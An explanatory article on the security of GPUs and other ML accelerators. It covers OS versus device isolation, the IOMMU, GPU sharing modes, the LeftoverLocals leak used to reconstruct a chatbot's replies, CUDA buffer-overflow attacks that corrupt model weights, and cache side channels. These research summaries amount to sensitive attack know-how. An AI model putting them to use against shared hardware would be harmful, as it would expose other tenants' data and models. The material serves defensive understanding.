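# Security of GPUs and other accelerators that run machine learning workloads

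## What an operating system protects, and what an accelerator does outside it

Most machine learning runs on heterogeneous systems, computers that divide their work among different kinds of processor. The CPU runs the operating system and ordinary programs, and passes the heavy arithmetic to one or more accelerators, which are processors built for particular computations. *Microarchitectural Attacks in Heterogeneous Systems*, a 2022 survey by Naghibijouybari, Koruyeh and Abu-Ghazaleh, lists the common accelerators: graphics processing units (GPUs), which began in graphics and now do general parallel computation; field-programmable gate arrays, whose circuits a customer can reconfigure; and chips for a single domain, such as the tensor processing units (TPUs) in data centres and the neural processing units (NPUs) that sit close to the CPU.

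Operating systems have kept programs on a CPU apart for decades, but they are not directly involved in most of what happens inside an accelerator. An accelerator has its own scheduler, its own firmware (software that runs on small controllers inside the device), and often its own memory. Keeping one customer's data from another therefore depends on the accelerator's hardware and its maker's software as well as on the operating system.

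### How an operating system keeps programs apart

A CPU runs code at several privilege levels. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs at a high level, and ordinary programs run at the lowest. Instructions that change memory mappings or control devices work only at the kernel's level. If an ordinary program tries to run one, the CPU blocks the instruction and switches to the kernel.

A second mechanism separates the programs' memory. The operating system divides memory into pages, typically of 4 kB on the x86-64 processors in most servers, and keeps a page table for each program. The table maps the program's addresses, called virtual addresses, to places in physical memory and records what access the program has to each page. *TME-Box* (2024), a paper on isolation in Intel processors, describes how the CPU's memory management unit translates these addresses. The unit also caches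 frequently used mappings. Because each program has its own table, two programs can use the same virtual address to reach different memory, and a program has no address for a page that its table doesn't include.

The kernel fills in the table beforehand, and the hardware applies it to every read and write, so the kernel does not inspect each one itself.

A program makes a system call when it needs to do anything beyond its own memory, such as open a file or use a device. The system call instruction switches the CPU to the kernel at a fixed entry point, where the kernel checks the request and either carries it out or refuses it. On Linux, programs send device-specific commands through a system call named ioctl, which is important for accelerators.

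Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the classic statement of the aim in 1975 and called it complete mediation. *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, a course page on their paper, words it as "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Page tables and system calls together come close to this on a CPU. On an accelerator, it takes some work to find out which part makes the check and who wrote the rules it applies.

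### One request, from the CPU to the GPU and back

Suppose a server runs a language model on an NVIDIA GPU. The model's weights are already in GPU memory when a user's prompt arrives over the network. The server program turns the prompt into tokens (numbers that stand for pieces of text). The GPU must then fetch the tokens and run the model on them.

NVIDIA's driver software consists of a library that runs inside the server program, with that program's rights, and a kernel driver that runs at the kernel's privilege level. Only the kernel driver can protect other programs, because any program can alter or replace its own copy of the library. In *VUDA*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did something similar for a harmless purpose. They loaded a small library into an application, intercepted the calls that NVIDIA's library makes to the kernel driver, and changed how the GPU scheduled the application's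 work, without modifying the driver.

When the server program starts, it makes system calls that lead the kernel driver to allocate GPU memory, build page tables for the GPU, and create a channel, which is a command queue plus the state the GPU needs to run it. According to Xu and colleagues, the driver then gathers channels into groups and gives the GPU a list of the runnable groups, and the GPU's hardware scheduler runs each in turn for a slice of time. Up to this point, the operating system can observe every request, and the driver can refuse any of them.

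After that, a program submits work to the GPU without entering the kernel. Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026) traced the steps in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*. The library writes the commands into a buffer, adds an 8-byte entry with the buffer's address and length to the channel's queue, and advances a pointer that marks the end of the queue. It then writes the channel's number to a doorbell, a GPU register that the kernel driver has mapped into the program's address space. The CPU's memory unit checks that the program may write to those addresses, but nothing on the CPU checks the commands themselves.

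These submissions normally bypass the operating system, which made them hard for Yan and colleagues to record. Sampling the queue at intervals would have missed submissions or caught them half-written, so the researchers modified the kernel driver and set a hardware watchpoint on the doorbell. A watchpoint is a CPU debugging feature that halts a program when it touches a chosen address. An operating system could watch every submission this way, but each one would then require a kernel entry, which the design is meant to avoid.

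Once the doorbell rings, the GPU fetches the queue entry and the commands by direct memory access (DMA), in which the device reads or writes the host's memory itself, without the CPU copying the data. The GPU then distributes the commands to its engines. A copy engine can bring in the tokens, also by DMA, and the compute units run the model.

Every address in this work is virtual, and the GPU translates it with its own memory management unit. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement on NVIDIA hardware. Each process has its own GPU page tables, which the kernel driver writes and which are stored in the GPU's memory. Each entry holds a physical page number, a read-only bit, a privilege bit and a two-bit field that determines whether a GPU program's access goes to GPU memory or host memory. Xu and colleagues found that each channel selects its page table independently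 of the group that determines when the channel runs, so two programs can run in the same time slice and still have separate memory.

NVIDIA's GPUs contain a small controller, the GPU System Processor, whose firmware initialises the device and manages its resources. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how the kernel driver and this firmware exchange messages through two queues in host memory, one for commands and one for status reports. The kernel can read unencrypted messages, but it cannot observe what the firmware does between them.

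After the model has run, the last command in the batch makes the GPU write an agreed value to an agreed address. The engines execute commands in order, so once the value appears, every earlier command has finished. The server program checks that address and reads the result. A language model produces its reply about one token at a time, so a reply of a few hundred words repeats much of this path hundreds of times.

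| Step | What checks the access | Visible to the operating system |
|---|---|---|
| Create a channel, allocate GPU memory | Kernel driver | Yes, as system calls |
| Write commands, ring the doorbell | CPU memory unit, for the address only | Not in ordinary operation |
| Choose which group runs next | GPU scheduler, from the driver's list | The list, but not each switch |
| Fetch commands and tokens by DMA | GPU memory unit, then the IOMMU if it is on | Only if the IOMMU blocks an access |
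| Run the model in GPU memory | GPU memory unit | No |
| Write the completion value | GPU memory unit, then the IOMMU if it is on | As a changed value in memory |

On AMD GPUs under Linux, how a program submits work depends on which part of the kernel driver it uses. Machine learning software normally uses the compute part, called KFD, and there too a program writes to its own queue and rings a doorbell without entering the kernel. Graphics programs have usually passed their commands to the kernel driver in a system call, and the driver places them on a "kernel queue", which the Linux kernel documentation describes as the current default. AMD has since extended direct submission to graphics and other engines, in a design that the documentation's *User Mode Queues* page likens to KFD. The kernel driver checks the addresses and the doorbell number when an application creates a queue, and the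 application then submits work straight to firmware. The page gives lower overhead and the GPU's ability to submit work to itself as the reasons for this design.

Engineers had already given applications direct access to devices in fast networking and storage, where it is called kernel bypass. *CAPIO* (2025) explains that an application with this access had to be fully trusted, because the hardware could not restrict it to particular registers within the region that the system had mapped for it. AMD's design narrows that region to a 4 kB doorbell page, which holds 512 doorbells of 8 bytes each. The kernel sometimes waits for a user's queue to finish, so AMD also had to guard against forged completion values. It added a special command that writes the value to memory that the user's queue can read but not write.

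None of this breaks complete mediation outright, since memory accesses on a CPU also bypass the kernel and aren't considered a security hole. But users have to take more on trust with a GPU. The kernel writes the CPU's page tables in a documented format, using code from its own developers. A vendor's driver writes the GPU's page tables, and the vendor's firmware and partly undocumented hardware enforce them.

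### The IOMMU, and what it leaves unchecked

An accelerator can do the most harm to the rest of the machine through direct memory access (DMA), which lets it read and write system memory. The Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* page, which covers direct access to devices from ordinary programs, calls DMA by far the most critical aspect of a device's interface because this access puts the whole system at risk.

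The defence is the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which sits between devices and host memory and does for a device what the CPU's memory management unit does for a program. The operating system writes a table of the pages that a device may reach. The IOMMU translates each address the device sends and blocks any that have no entry in the table. This gives the operating system back some of the control it gave up when it let programs ring doorbells.

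The IOMMU confines an accelerator's DMA only where it is on and translating addresses, which is less common than one might expect. Microsoft introduced IOMMU-based GPU isolation in Windows 10 version 1803, but according to its *IOMMU-based GPU isolation* page, the default covers only PCs with a particular browser-isolation feature switched on. Lin and colleagues write that all major vendors, including AMD, recommend enabling the IOMMU. But for Instinct, AMD's data-centre accelerator line, the company's *Input-Output Memory Management Unit (IOMMU)* page recommends "passthrough" mode, which keeps interrupt remapping but turns off memory remapping. An administrator who follows that advice has an IOMMU that is enabled but does not confine the accelerator's DMA.

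Some traffic never reaches the IOMMU. A GPU's accesses to its own memory stay on the card. According to the Linux kernel documentation, devices in the same enclosure, or behind certain bridges, may also exchange data directly without going through the IOMMU. Linux therefore assigns devices to users in groups, each the smallest set that it can isolate from the rest. In machines with several accelerators, much of the traffic between them runs over dedicated links. AMD notes that its Instinct accelerators use such links, rather than the PCIe bus, to access one another's memory.

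For accesses that do reach it, the IOMMU checks an address and a direction. In its simplest use it applies one table to a whole device, so that when a GPU works for two programs it cannot tell whose access it is passing. It works by the page, and a buffer that fills half a page exposes the other half. It also ignores content. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where NVIDIA's kernel driver reads a length or an index from memory that the GPU can write and uses it without a check. The IOMMU permits those writes, as it must, since the driver and the GPU need the memory to communicate. With control over the GPU's page tables, the researchers used one such place to gain full administrator rights on the host while the IOMMU was on. (How they won that control belongs with memory faults, below.)

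A guarantee's trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, include all the trusted hardware, firmware and software, and a flaw in any part puts the guarantee at risk. For the request above, the base includes the CPU, the kernel, the kernel driver, the GPU with its memory unit and firmware, and the IOMMU. It excludes the user-level library, because protecting other programs does not depend on it. Shrinking the base by isolating the driver in its own compartment requires confining the device too. *SoK* (2024), a survey of frameworks that isolate drivers this way, points out that a malicious driver might still use its device's DMA to reach any kernel memory. Designers often compare trusted computing bases by size, reasoning that less code has fewer bugs, but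 Wang and Oswald consider it unreasonable to compare them on size alone.

### Shared memory, NPUs and TPUs

The path so far assumed a discrete GPU, a separate device with its own memory. An APU puts CPU and GPU cores on one chip, usually with one shared physical memory, so the tokens don't have to cross a bus. It can also change which software controls the page tables. Microsoft's *IoMmu model* page describes an arrangement for Windows in which each process has a single virtual address space for both processors, managed by the operating system's memory manager. The GPU sends the IOMMU a virtual address with a process address space identifier (PASID), a number identifying the process the access belongs to, and the IOMMU translates the address using the shared page table.

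This gives the operating system more control over memory than it has with a discrete GPU, because its own table governs each program's GPU memory accesses. It gives the kernel no more visibility into the GPU's commands or its internal scheduling. The CPU and GPU also share the same memory chips, which matters for side channels and memory faults.

Server chips have moved in a similar direction. Wang and Oswald cite NVIDIA's Grace Hopper, in which a CPU and an H100 GPU share memory coherently, meaning that each processor sees the other's writes without software copying data. An ordinary discrete GPU can imitate a common address space through what NVIDIA calls unified virtual memory. The kernel driver moves pages between the CPU's and GPU's memories as each processor accesses them, so it takes part in memory access, which it otherwise does not.

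On an NPU, the kernel can handle every request a program makes. *AMD NPU* (Santan, 2024) describes the NPU in AMD's laptop and desktop APUs. This NPU is a grid of small processors that firmware can divide by columns into partitions. A program asks the kernel driver for a context, and the driver chooses the columns. The firmware sets up the partition and labels memory accesses from it with the program's PASID. For each piece of work, the program passes a command buffer to the driver and sleeps. The driver forwards the command through a mailbox, and an interrupt reports completion.

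The kernel can therefore count and refuse individual commands here, which it cannot do with a doorbell, but it still does not control what a command does. The firmware executes the instructions that start DMA transfers from a 64 MB buffer that the program can write. The PASID limits which memory those transfers can reach. The firmware sets the PASID and changes it each time a shared partition passes to another program. If the firmware set it incorrectly, one program's work could reach another's memory even though the driver's records were correct.

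gVisor is a sandbox that reimplements much of the Linux kernel's interface in an ordinary process, so that an untrusted program seldom touches the real kernel. Its isolation is weaker for programs that use accelerators. gVisor's *TPU Support* page explains that the sandbox passes a program's ioctl commands to the host's driver for Google's TPUs after checking only that each is on a list of permitted commands. It does not validate DMA buffers. The page's stated reason is that Linux, which gVisor emulates, itself has limited control over an external device's memory isolation and scheduling. From the fifth TPU generation on, the Linux interface in use could set up IOMMU protection, but the application would have to arrange it, and a hostile application has no reason to. gVisor's *GPU Support* page warns that each further driver capability an administrator allows exposes more of the host's driver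 to the sandboxed program.

### What there is to protect

The most valuable asset is usually the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, because anyone who copies them has the model. The weights stay in accelerator memory for as long as the server runs, so an attacker can copy them slowly.

Prompts and replies belong to users and may contain anything from medical questions to source code. While a model generates a reply, the server also stores the intermediate attention values computed for each earlier token, so that the model does not have to compute them again. Engineers call this store the key-value cache, though its "keys" are unrelated to cryptography. Because the cache is derived from the conversation, it needs the same secrecy. Servers often keep it after a request ends and reuse it for later requests that begin with the same text.

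Cryptographic keys are small and may stay in GPU memory only briefly. The short stay makes them harder to steal, but theft is still possible. Lin and colleagues tested an NVIDIA library for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, and they recovered some secret keys even though a key stayed in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds.

The last asset is the correctness of results, which needs a different kind of protection because an attacker can corrupt a result without reading any data. Lin and colleagues changed a single branch instruction in a mathematics library in GPU memory, and the accuracy of five image classifiers fell from between 57 and 80 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. The classifiers still returned well-formed answers at nearly the same speed, and users have no ordinary way to inspect the code in a GPU's memory.

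### Four attackers

Whether a protection works depends on what the attacker already controls. Four cases cover most of the published attacks.

A co-tenant is another customer whose workload runs on the same accelerator, either at the same time or in turn, depending on how the provider divides it. As an attacker, the co-tenant controls all the code in its own container or virtual machine, perhaps including the virtual machine's kernel, but nothing on the host. The page tables, the GPU's memory unit and the provider's settings separate the co-tenant from everyone else.

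An unprivileged local program runs on the victim's machine under an account without administrator rights. It might be a download or a web page, since Naghibijouybari and colleagues note that web standards increasingly let pages use the accelerator. The program calls the same kernel driver as the victim's programs, often with no virtual machine separating them. The attack in *GPUBreach* requires only the ability to run ordinary GPU code, so a single-user workstation is also at risk.

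The machine's operator controls the host: its operating system, its hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) and its kernel drivers. The operator may be a cloud provider, a dishonest employee, or an intruder who has taken over the host. Wang and Oswald write that designers of protected environments assume an attacker who can execute any instruction at privileged levels, start and stop the victim's program at will, and control memory mapping, devices and CPU scheduling. The protections described so far do little against the operator, because the operator fills in the tables. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), for example, a hypervisor that cannot itself read a customer's protected memory could program a device to read or write it by DMA if the IOMMU in AMD's processors did not also check who owns the page. Trusted execution environments are hardware-protected spaces designed to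 keep the operator out.

Wang and Oswald describe attackers with physical access who measure power use or electromagnetic emissions, and others who cause faults. The mildest fault attacks disturb the clock or the supply voltage and leave the chip intact; stronger ones require opening the package, and the most invasive put probes on the circuit. Data centre operators often have physical access too, so a design that withstands any software attack by an operator may still fail against a physical one.

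## Keeping workloads apart on a shared accelerator

A provider that puts two customers, A and B, on one GPU should isolate them in three ways. First, A's code should not be able to read or write memory (including registers and the small stores inside the chip) that currently belongs to B, unless B has chosen to share it. Second, when A receives memory that B used earlier, it should find nothing there that B wrote. Third, nothing A does should be able to make B's work fail or push its speed below the share that the provider promised.

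A GPU can provide one of these guarantees without providing another. Page tables, for instance, keep live memory separate, but they record only who may use a page now, not whether it still holds a previous user's data. Independence is also a matter of degree. In the strictest form, B's work would take the same time whatever A did, but no vendor promises this for a shared GPU. Side-channel attacks measure the small timing differences that remain.

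### Five ways to allocate a GPU

Processes ordinarily share a GPU by time-slicing, the turn-taking described earlier. Each process has its own context, which holds its address space, memory allocations and queued work. *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) explains that work from different processes can only alternate under time-slicing. A small model that keeps a tenth of the GPU busy leaves the rest idle throughout its slice.

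NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) fills that idle capacity. A server process puts all its clients' work in one shared context, so the GPU can run work from several clients within the same time slice.

Sources differ on whether MPS isolates its clients' memory. Wang and Oswald write in their survey that MPS lacks the address-space isolation of true GPU virtualisation and does not suit systems with several tenants. NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* states that client processes have fully isolated GPU address spaces. This fits the finding of Xu and colleagues that a channel selects its page table independently of the group it runs in. Wang and Oswald may be describing GPUs older than the Volta generation of 2017, on which clients did share an address space.

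By default, the MPS server accepts only clients that run under its own user account. An administrator can admit other users, but NVIDIA warns that this mode drops isolation between them. A fatal fault in one client also stops every other client on the GPU and can spread to clients on other GPUs. In NVIDIA's example, client A runs on GPU 0, client B on GPUs 0 and 1, and client C on GPU 1. A fatal fault in A also stops B, which shares GPU 0 with A, and C, which shares GPU 1 with B. Pressing Ctrl-C at the wrong moment can also cause hangs or corrupted data in the other clients.

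Administrators can cap the threads and memory that each client of NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) uses. The thread cap doesn't reserve hardware for a client, so two clients may still run on the same streaming multiprocessor, the basic block of compute units in NVIDIA GPUs. The guide *GPU sharing with Multi-Process Service* recommends MPS for "cooperating workloads" on Kubernetes, a widely used system that runs containers across clusters.

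Software can fix part of this weakness. Liu and colleagues traced 19 kinds of fault through NVIDIA's driver. Fourteen arise when the GPU's memory unit cannot translate an address, and an open-source part of the kernel driver handles them. The researchers changed that part to redirect a bad access to a dummy page, so that the hardware can translate the address, and then stop only the offending client. This contained every memory fault that ordinary programs could trigger and that would otherwise have spread. They cite a study of more than 2.1 million GPU-hours in which memory faults made up 94 per cent of faults. The other five kinds, such as an illegal instruction, go through closed firmware. The researchers could not contain those, only recover from them quickly, and in one case study they restored full throughput in 355 milliseconds. Since driver r610, NVIDIA has offered its own containment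 between clients that have fixed, separate sets of SMs, but this arrangement gives up some of the flexibility that makes MPS attractive.

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which NVIDIA introduced with the Ampere generation, divides the hardware of one GPU into as many as seven instances. Each instance has its own SMs and its own route through the memory system: ports on the on-chip network, banks of the second-level cache, memory controllers and address buses. An instance that floods its own cache or saturates its own memory should therefore not affect the others. The sizes are fixed, and according to Liu and colleagues, an administrator cannot change the division without first draining the running jobs.

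With MPS, some Blackwell GPUs can appear as several "locality domain" devices, which place computation near the memory it uses. This feature resembles MIG but guarantees much less isolation. All the domains of one GPU share access permissions, and NVIDIA notes that the least restrictive setting applies to all of them. If one domain has read-only access to some memory and another has none, both can read it.

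A virtual GPU (vGPU) gives each virtual machine what looks like its own device. NVIDIA's manager software runs in the hypervisor and assigns each vGPU a fixed part of the GPU's memory, which stays reserved until the vGPU is destroyed. The vGPUs either take turns on the compute hardware (time-slicing) or each run on their own MIG instance. On two recent Blackwell server cards, several vGPUs can also take turns inside one instance. NVIDIA claims strong hardware isolation of memory and faults both for ordinary time-slicing and for vGPUs with their own MIG instance, but it recommends ordinary time-slicing only where customers do not need strict separation of compute.

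The last option is pass-through, in which the hypervisor assigns a whole GPU to one virtual machine (VM). The VM's kernel driver controls the GPU, and the IOMMU confines the GPU's DMA to that VM's memory.

| Mode | Live memory | Leftover data | Speed and failures | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Separate | No stated promise | Turns, but no guaranteed speed | Page tables, GPU scheduler |
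| MPS | Separate address spaces; isolation between users dropped in multi-user mode | No stated promise | Caps only; a fatal fault can end all clients, except across fixed SM partitions from driver r610 | Page tables, MPS server |
| MIG | Separate | No stated promise | Own cache and memory bandwidth; faults contained | Partitioned hardware |
| vGPU, time-sliced | Separate, fixed share | No stated promise | Faults contained; turns on the compute hardware | Hypervisor software, GPU memory unit and scheduler |
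| vGPU on MIG | Separate, fixed share | No stated promise | As for MIG | Hypervisor software, partitioned hardware |
| Pass-through | No other tenant on the device | Depends on the reset between tenants | No other tenant on the device | Hypervisor, IOMMU |

These are mostly the vendor's claims, and they have limits. Overheating or an uncorrectable hardware error can force a reset of the whole card, which stops every tenant no matter how the provider has divided the card. Tenants can also harm each other through shared memory chips. *Not so Refreshing*, a study presented at a USENIX conference, describes an attacker who provokes the pauses that memory inserts to prevent Rowhammer faults, slowing other applications by a factor of more than 4.8 on average. MIG's separate memory controllers should contain such an attack, but turn-taking alone would not. Research on side channels has found that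 information still leaks between MIG instances despite their separate hardware paths.

### Data left behind

NVIDIA's overviews of MPS, MIG and vGPU contain no guarantee that memory is cleared between users. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) tested whether GPUs clear it in practice, using 11 devices from seven vendors.

They examined local memory, a fast store inside each of a GPU's compute units, typically 16 to 64 KB, where programs keep values they need repeatedly. (NVIDIA calls it shared memory.) In the test, one program, the writer, fills all the local memory with a known number, such as 123, and finishes. A second program, the listener, then declares an array in local memory, puts nothing in it, and copies out whatever it already contains. The listener can be shorter than ten lines and needs no special privileges.

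The writer's number turned up on GPUs from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm, including the integrated GPU in one of AMD's desktop APUs. Google reported that some Imagination GPUs leaked too. NVIDIA and Arm confirmed that their devices were unaffected, and the Intel hardware returned only zeros. Earlier academic work had found NVIDIA GPUs leaking memory between processes and even across virtualised environments, and Sorensen and Khlaaf suspect that this is why they found no leak on NVIDIA's GPUs.

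On a large GPU such as AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XT, which has 84 compute units with 64 KB of local memory each, one run of the listener collects about 5.5 MB. The victim in the demonstration was a chat session with a language model of 7 billion parameters and 33 layers. The reported leak was 181 MB per query, which matches 33 collections of 5.5 MB.

That is too little to copy the whole model, but the attack did not require stealing all of it. The attacker first compares stolen fragments of weights with openly published models until one matches, and downloads that model. The attacker then needs only the input to the last layer, *h*, which takes up 4 KB and fits into local memory whole. The layer's weight matrix, *W*, takes up 128 MB, but the attacker already has it from the download. The attacker steals *h*, computes *Wh*, and so obtains the next token of the victim's reply. A model with private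 weights would resist this version of the attack, since the attacker would not have *W*.

The reconstructed text was easy to follow. Some tokens appeared twice or went missing when the listener ran at the wrong moment, and a few were replaced by near neighbours, such as "Facebook" for another company's name. Sorensen and Khlaaf give no error rate. They had swapped one routine in the chat software for a more conventional version that keeps all of *h* in local memory. They write that a more complicated calculation would have worked on the original routine, but they did not demonstrate this.

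An open-source driver for AMD GPUs wiped local memory after each computation, but it did so by launching a second GPU program. An attacker's listener could enter the queue between the computation and the wipe. To prevent this, the computation and the wipe must run as a single step that nothing can interrupt.

As of the researchers' last status report, on 1 February 2024, Apple had confirmed fixes in its A17 and M3 chips, and an older iPad appeared to be patched, but a MacBook Air with an M2 chip still leaked. Qualcomm had fixed some devices through firmware, and Imagination had issued a corrected driver kit in December 2023. AMD confirmed that its devices were still affected and was investigating mitigations. Until a vendor's fix arrives, programmers can make each GPU program overwrite its local memory with zeros before it ends. Few can do this, because the relevant code is usually deep inside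 mathematics libraries. WebGPU, a standard that lets web pages run GPU code, initialises local memory automatically, and the researchers saw only zeros through it, even on vulnerable devices.

Providers also need to clear main GPU memory between tenants, because it holds gigabytes of model weights and key-value caches, far more than local memory does. This applies even when each tenant rents a whole GPU, since the next tenant could read data the previous one left in any memory on the card that the provider hasn't cleared.

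### Memory errors inside GPU programs

Page tables separate processes, but a model server often handles many customers' requests in a single process. If the server's GPU code has a memory bug, one customer's input may corrupt data that all the others depend on, even when the sharing mode works as documented.

The classic bug of this kind is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of an array and overwrites the memory next to it. Programs for NVIDIA GPUs use CUDA, which extends C and C++, languages that do not check array bounds. *Buffer overflow vulnerabilities in CUDA* (2015), by Andrea Miele, showed that such overflows could redirect a GPU program's execution. Miele found no concrete threat at the time, but warned that one could arise if general-purpose GPU software spread and CPUs and GPUs became tightly integrated.

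CUDA gives programs several kinds of memory, some private to a single thread. In *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit*, Guo, Zhang and Yang (2024) found that on newer GPUs an overflow in one kind could reach data in another, and that one thread could reach another thread's private memory. Return addresses are sometimes stored in that private memory, so an attacker could make a function return to code the attacker chose.

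CPUs have had standard defences against this for years, and Guo and colleagues looked for three of them.

One memory protection rule is that a page may be writable or executable but never both, so that an attacker cannot send code disguised as data and then run it. NVIDIA GPUs did not enforce this rule, so programs could execute data pages and overwrite code pages. The GPU's page-table format had no bit to forbid execution, so preventing programs from executing data would require changing it. The format did have a read-only bit, but the driver never set it, even for code. When researchers set the bit, writes to the page failed, so a driver update could protect code pages on existing hardware.

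Another defence is the stack canary, a secret value between a function's arrays and its return address. An overflow that reaches the return address also overwrites the canary, so the function can detect the overflow by checking the canary before returning. NVIDIA had not adopted canaries. The remaining defence, address space layout randomisation (ASLR), moves code and data to unpredictable addresses. CUDA supported ASLR on ordinary machines but not under vGPU, so customers who chose vGPU for stronger separation from their neighbours lost a protection inside their own programs.

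To measure the damage, the researchers attacked four image classifiers on a vGPU with a data-centre card. The attacker was a remote user who could only submit an image. An oversized image overflowed an array and carried in code that overwrote weights in the model's first layer. Changing a tenth of those weights cut the accuracy of a vision transformer from 93.64 to 0.09 per cent and that of ResNet-50 from 84.97 to 58.21 per cent. A second attack used return-oriented programming, which reuses fragments of existing code, in this case NVIDIA's own library, instead of bringing in new code. This attack could not choose the values it wrote, and the vision transformer was still 92.78 per cent accurate after the same share of weights was changed.

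Guo and colleagues planted the bug themselves after finding no exploitable overflow in the major machine learning frameworks. They cite an earlier analysis that found 13 overflows in 7 of 175 common GPU programs. Their own experiment measures the consequences of such a bug but doesn't measure how likely one is.

Roels, Jacobs and Volckaert (2025), in *CUDA, Woulda, Shoulda*, checked the defences again a year later. NVIDIA's compiler now offered stack canaries as an option, but it left out functions whose arrays were all 40 bytes or smaller, and the researchers hijacked one of those. The canary can also be guessed, because a failed check stops only the GPU function, and the CPU program then launches the next function with the same canary. An attacker who can overwrite one byte at a time can therefore test each of the canary's seven random bytes separately, which takes at most 7 × 256 = 1,792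 attempts, compared with up to 256⁷ for guessing them all together.

ASLR did better than Guo and colleagues had reported, because it also moved NVIDIA's library code. But it moved all code pages by the same distance, so an attacker who learned one address could work out the rest. GPUs still allowed data to be executed as code. Roels and colleagues also found 278 usable code fragments in NVIDIA's library, where the earlier team had counted 52, and showed that they can be combined to perform any computation. An attacker would therefore have little need to inject code, so a ban on executing data would help less than it once seemed.

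Stronger defences exist mainly as research. *CuSafe* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that detects memory errors in running GPU programs. The tool slowed 44 test programs, including two Llama language models, by 13 per cent on average. That slowdown is modest for a tool of this kind, but it would matter to a company that pays for thousands of GPUs.

*WarpGuard* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents a tool that limits what an attacker can do with a memory error but doesn't prevent the error itself. Before a GPU program returns or jumps to an address it has read from memory, the tool checks that the destination is one the program may legitimately use, and halts the program if it isn't. The tool stopped the attacks in the paper's tests. However, it protects only those returns and jumps where the compiled code reveals enough to determine the valid destinations, and an attacker can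 still substitute one valid destination for another. The paper also reports that 86 of 125 compiled GPU programs and components contained no return or jump that an attacker could redirect this way, often because the compiler had merged small functions into larger ones. The tool would not catch an attacker who overwrites weights directly, since that requires no redirection.

### When CPU and GPU share one memory

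A stray write from a discrete GPU usually lands in the card's own memory, but on an APU it lands in memory that also holds CPU programs and the operating system's kernel. Only page tables keep the GPU's work separate from theirs, so one mistaken mapping may expose any program on the machine to the GPU.

Even correct mappings give GPU code more access than it would have on a discrete card. Where the CPU and GPU share one page table per process, as in the Windows arrangement described earlier, an overflow in GPU code can overwrite any memory that the CPU half of the same program can write to, including its function pointers. An attacker who controls those pointers controls a CPU program with access to files and the network. Miele warned of this tight integration.

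Software now brings the same problem to discrete GPUs. Recent Linux kernels and NVIDIA drivers support heterogeneous memory management, which lets GPU code use a program's host memory directly. In *GHost in the Shell*, Roh, Choi and colleagues present what they describe as the first exploit that starts in GPU code and uses this path to attack the host. A common address space spares programmers from copying data between the host and the GPU, but it also removes a barrier that had protected the host, even though it wasn't designed for security.

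Leftover data in main memory is easier to handle on an APU because the GPU uses ordinary system memory, which the operating system can clear before reusing, as it does for CPU programs. The operating system cannot clear the local memory inside the GPU's compute units the same way. The AMD APU and the Apple laptop chip in the LeftoverLocals tests both leaked data from local memory, although their operating systems keep CPU programs separate.

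Independence between workloads is harder to achieve because the CPU and GPU share memory bandwidth, so a demanding GPU job can slow down programs that don't use the GPU. Dividing the GPU's cores among users would not prevent this unless the system also rationed memory traffic across both processors.

### What sharing saves, and what exclusive devices cost

Providers share GPUs among workloads because a single job often doesn't need a whole one. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, and Liu and colleagues expect future generations to have hundreds of gigabytes, while many services run small models with irregular traffic. Seven services that each need a seventh of a GPU occupy seven GPUs if each has its own, but only one if they fit into MIG instances.

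Workloads seldom match a MIG size exactly. A service that needs slightly more than one size provides must take the next size up and leave the extra capacity unused. MPS packs work more tightly, but a service that must survive a neighbour's crash needs a spare copy elsewhere, which can double its GPU use and cancel out the saving.

Giving a tenant exclusive use of a GPU means that no co-tenant shares its memory, caches or scheduler. Sorensen and Khlaaf call this a blunt mitigation. They thought it unlikely that large cloud providers such as AWS and Azure would let customers share a GPU in a way that exposed local memory, but could not confirm this from public documentation.

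*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) lists what a tenant with its own GPUs still shares with others: the links between hosts and GPUs, the fast connections among GPUs, and the data centre's networks. It cites one attack that reconstructed a model from traffic on the link between CPU and GPU, and another in which a host that took no part in the work read GPU memory while that link was idle. Both required more access than an ordinary co-tenant has: physical access to the link in one case and control of a driver in the other.

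The cost of exclusive use also depends on the model. A model that keeps several GPUs busy around the clock needs whole devices anyway, so exclusive use adds no cost. Models of that size also tend to have the most expensive weights. The choice is harder for operators of small models with uneven traffic, who may have to pay for a private GPU that sits idle most of the day. If all the workloads belong to one organisation, MPS is usually a reasonable risk, since the most likely harm is a crash. For customers who have no reason to trust one another, a vGPU on its own MIG instance is the better choice based on the documented guarantees, and the customer should ask how the provider clears the memory before the next tenant arrives.

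## Side channels between processors and tenants

In all the attacks on secrecy described so far, the attacker reads someone else's data in memory. An attacker can also learn about another program on the same hardware without reading its data. The programs compete for caches, links and driver time, which changes how long each program's operations take.

In a side channel, a spy program measures such an effect to infer something about a victim that doesn't cooperate. In a covert channel, a sender that already holds a secret cooperates with a receiver it is forbidden to communicate with. The sender is often malicious code hidden in the victim's software. In the usual scheme, described by Naghibijouybari and colleagues, the sender creates contention for a shared resource to send a 1 and stays idle to send a 0, while the receiver times its own accesses to that resource.

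Correct page tables stop a program from reading memory it has no right to read, but they stop neither kind of channel. A page table determines whether an access may go ahead and doesn't specify how long it should take. The spies in this section read only their own memory, so the hardware rightly allows every access. Page tables also create some of the channels, because the hardware keeps recent translations in buffers that tenants share.

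### Caches and address translation on one GPU

A cache is small, so one program's data pushes out another's. In a technique called Prime+Probe, a spy program fills part of a cache with its own data, waits while the victim program runs, and times how long it takes to read the data back. A slow read means the victim used that part of the cache.

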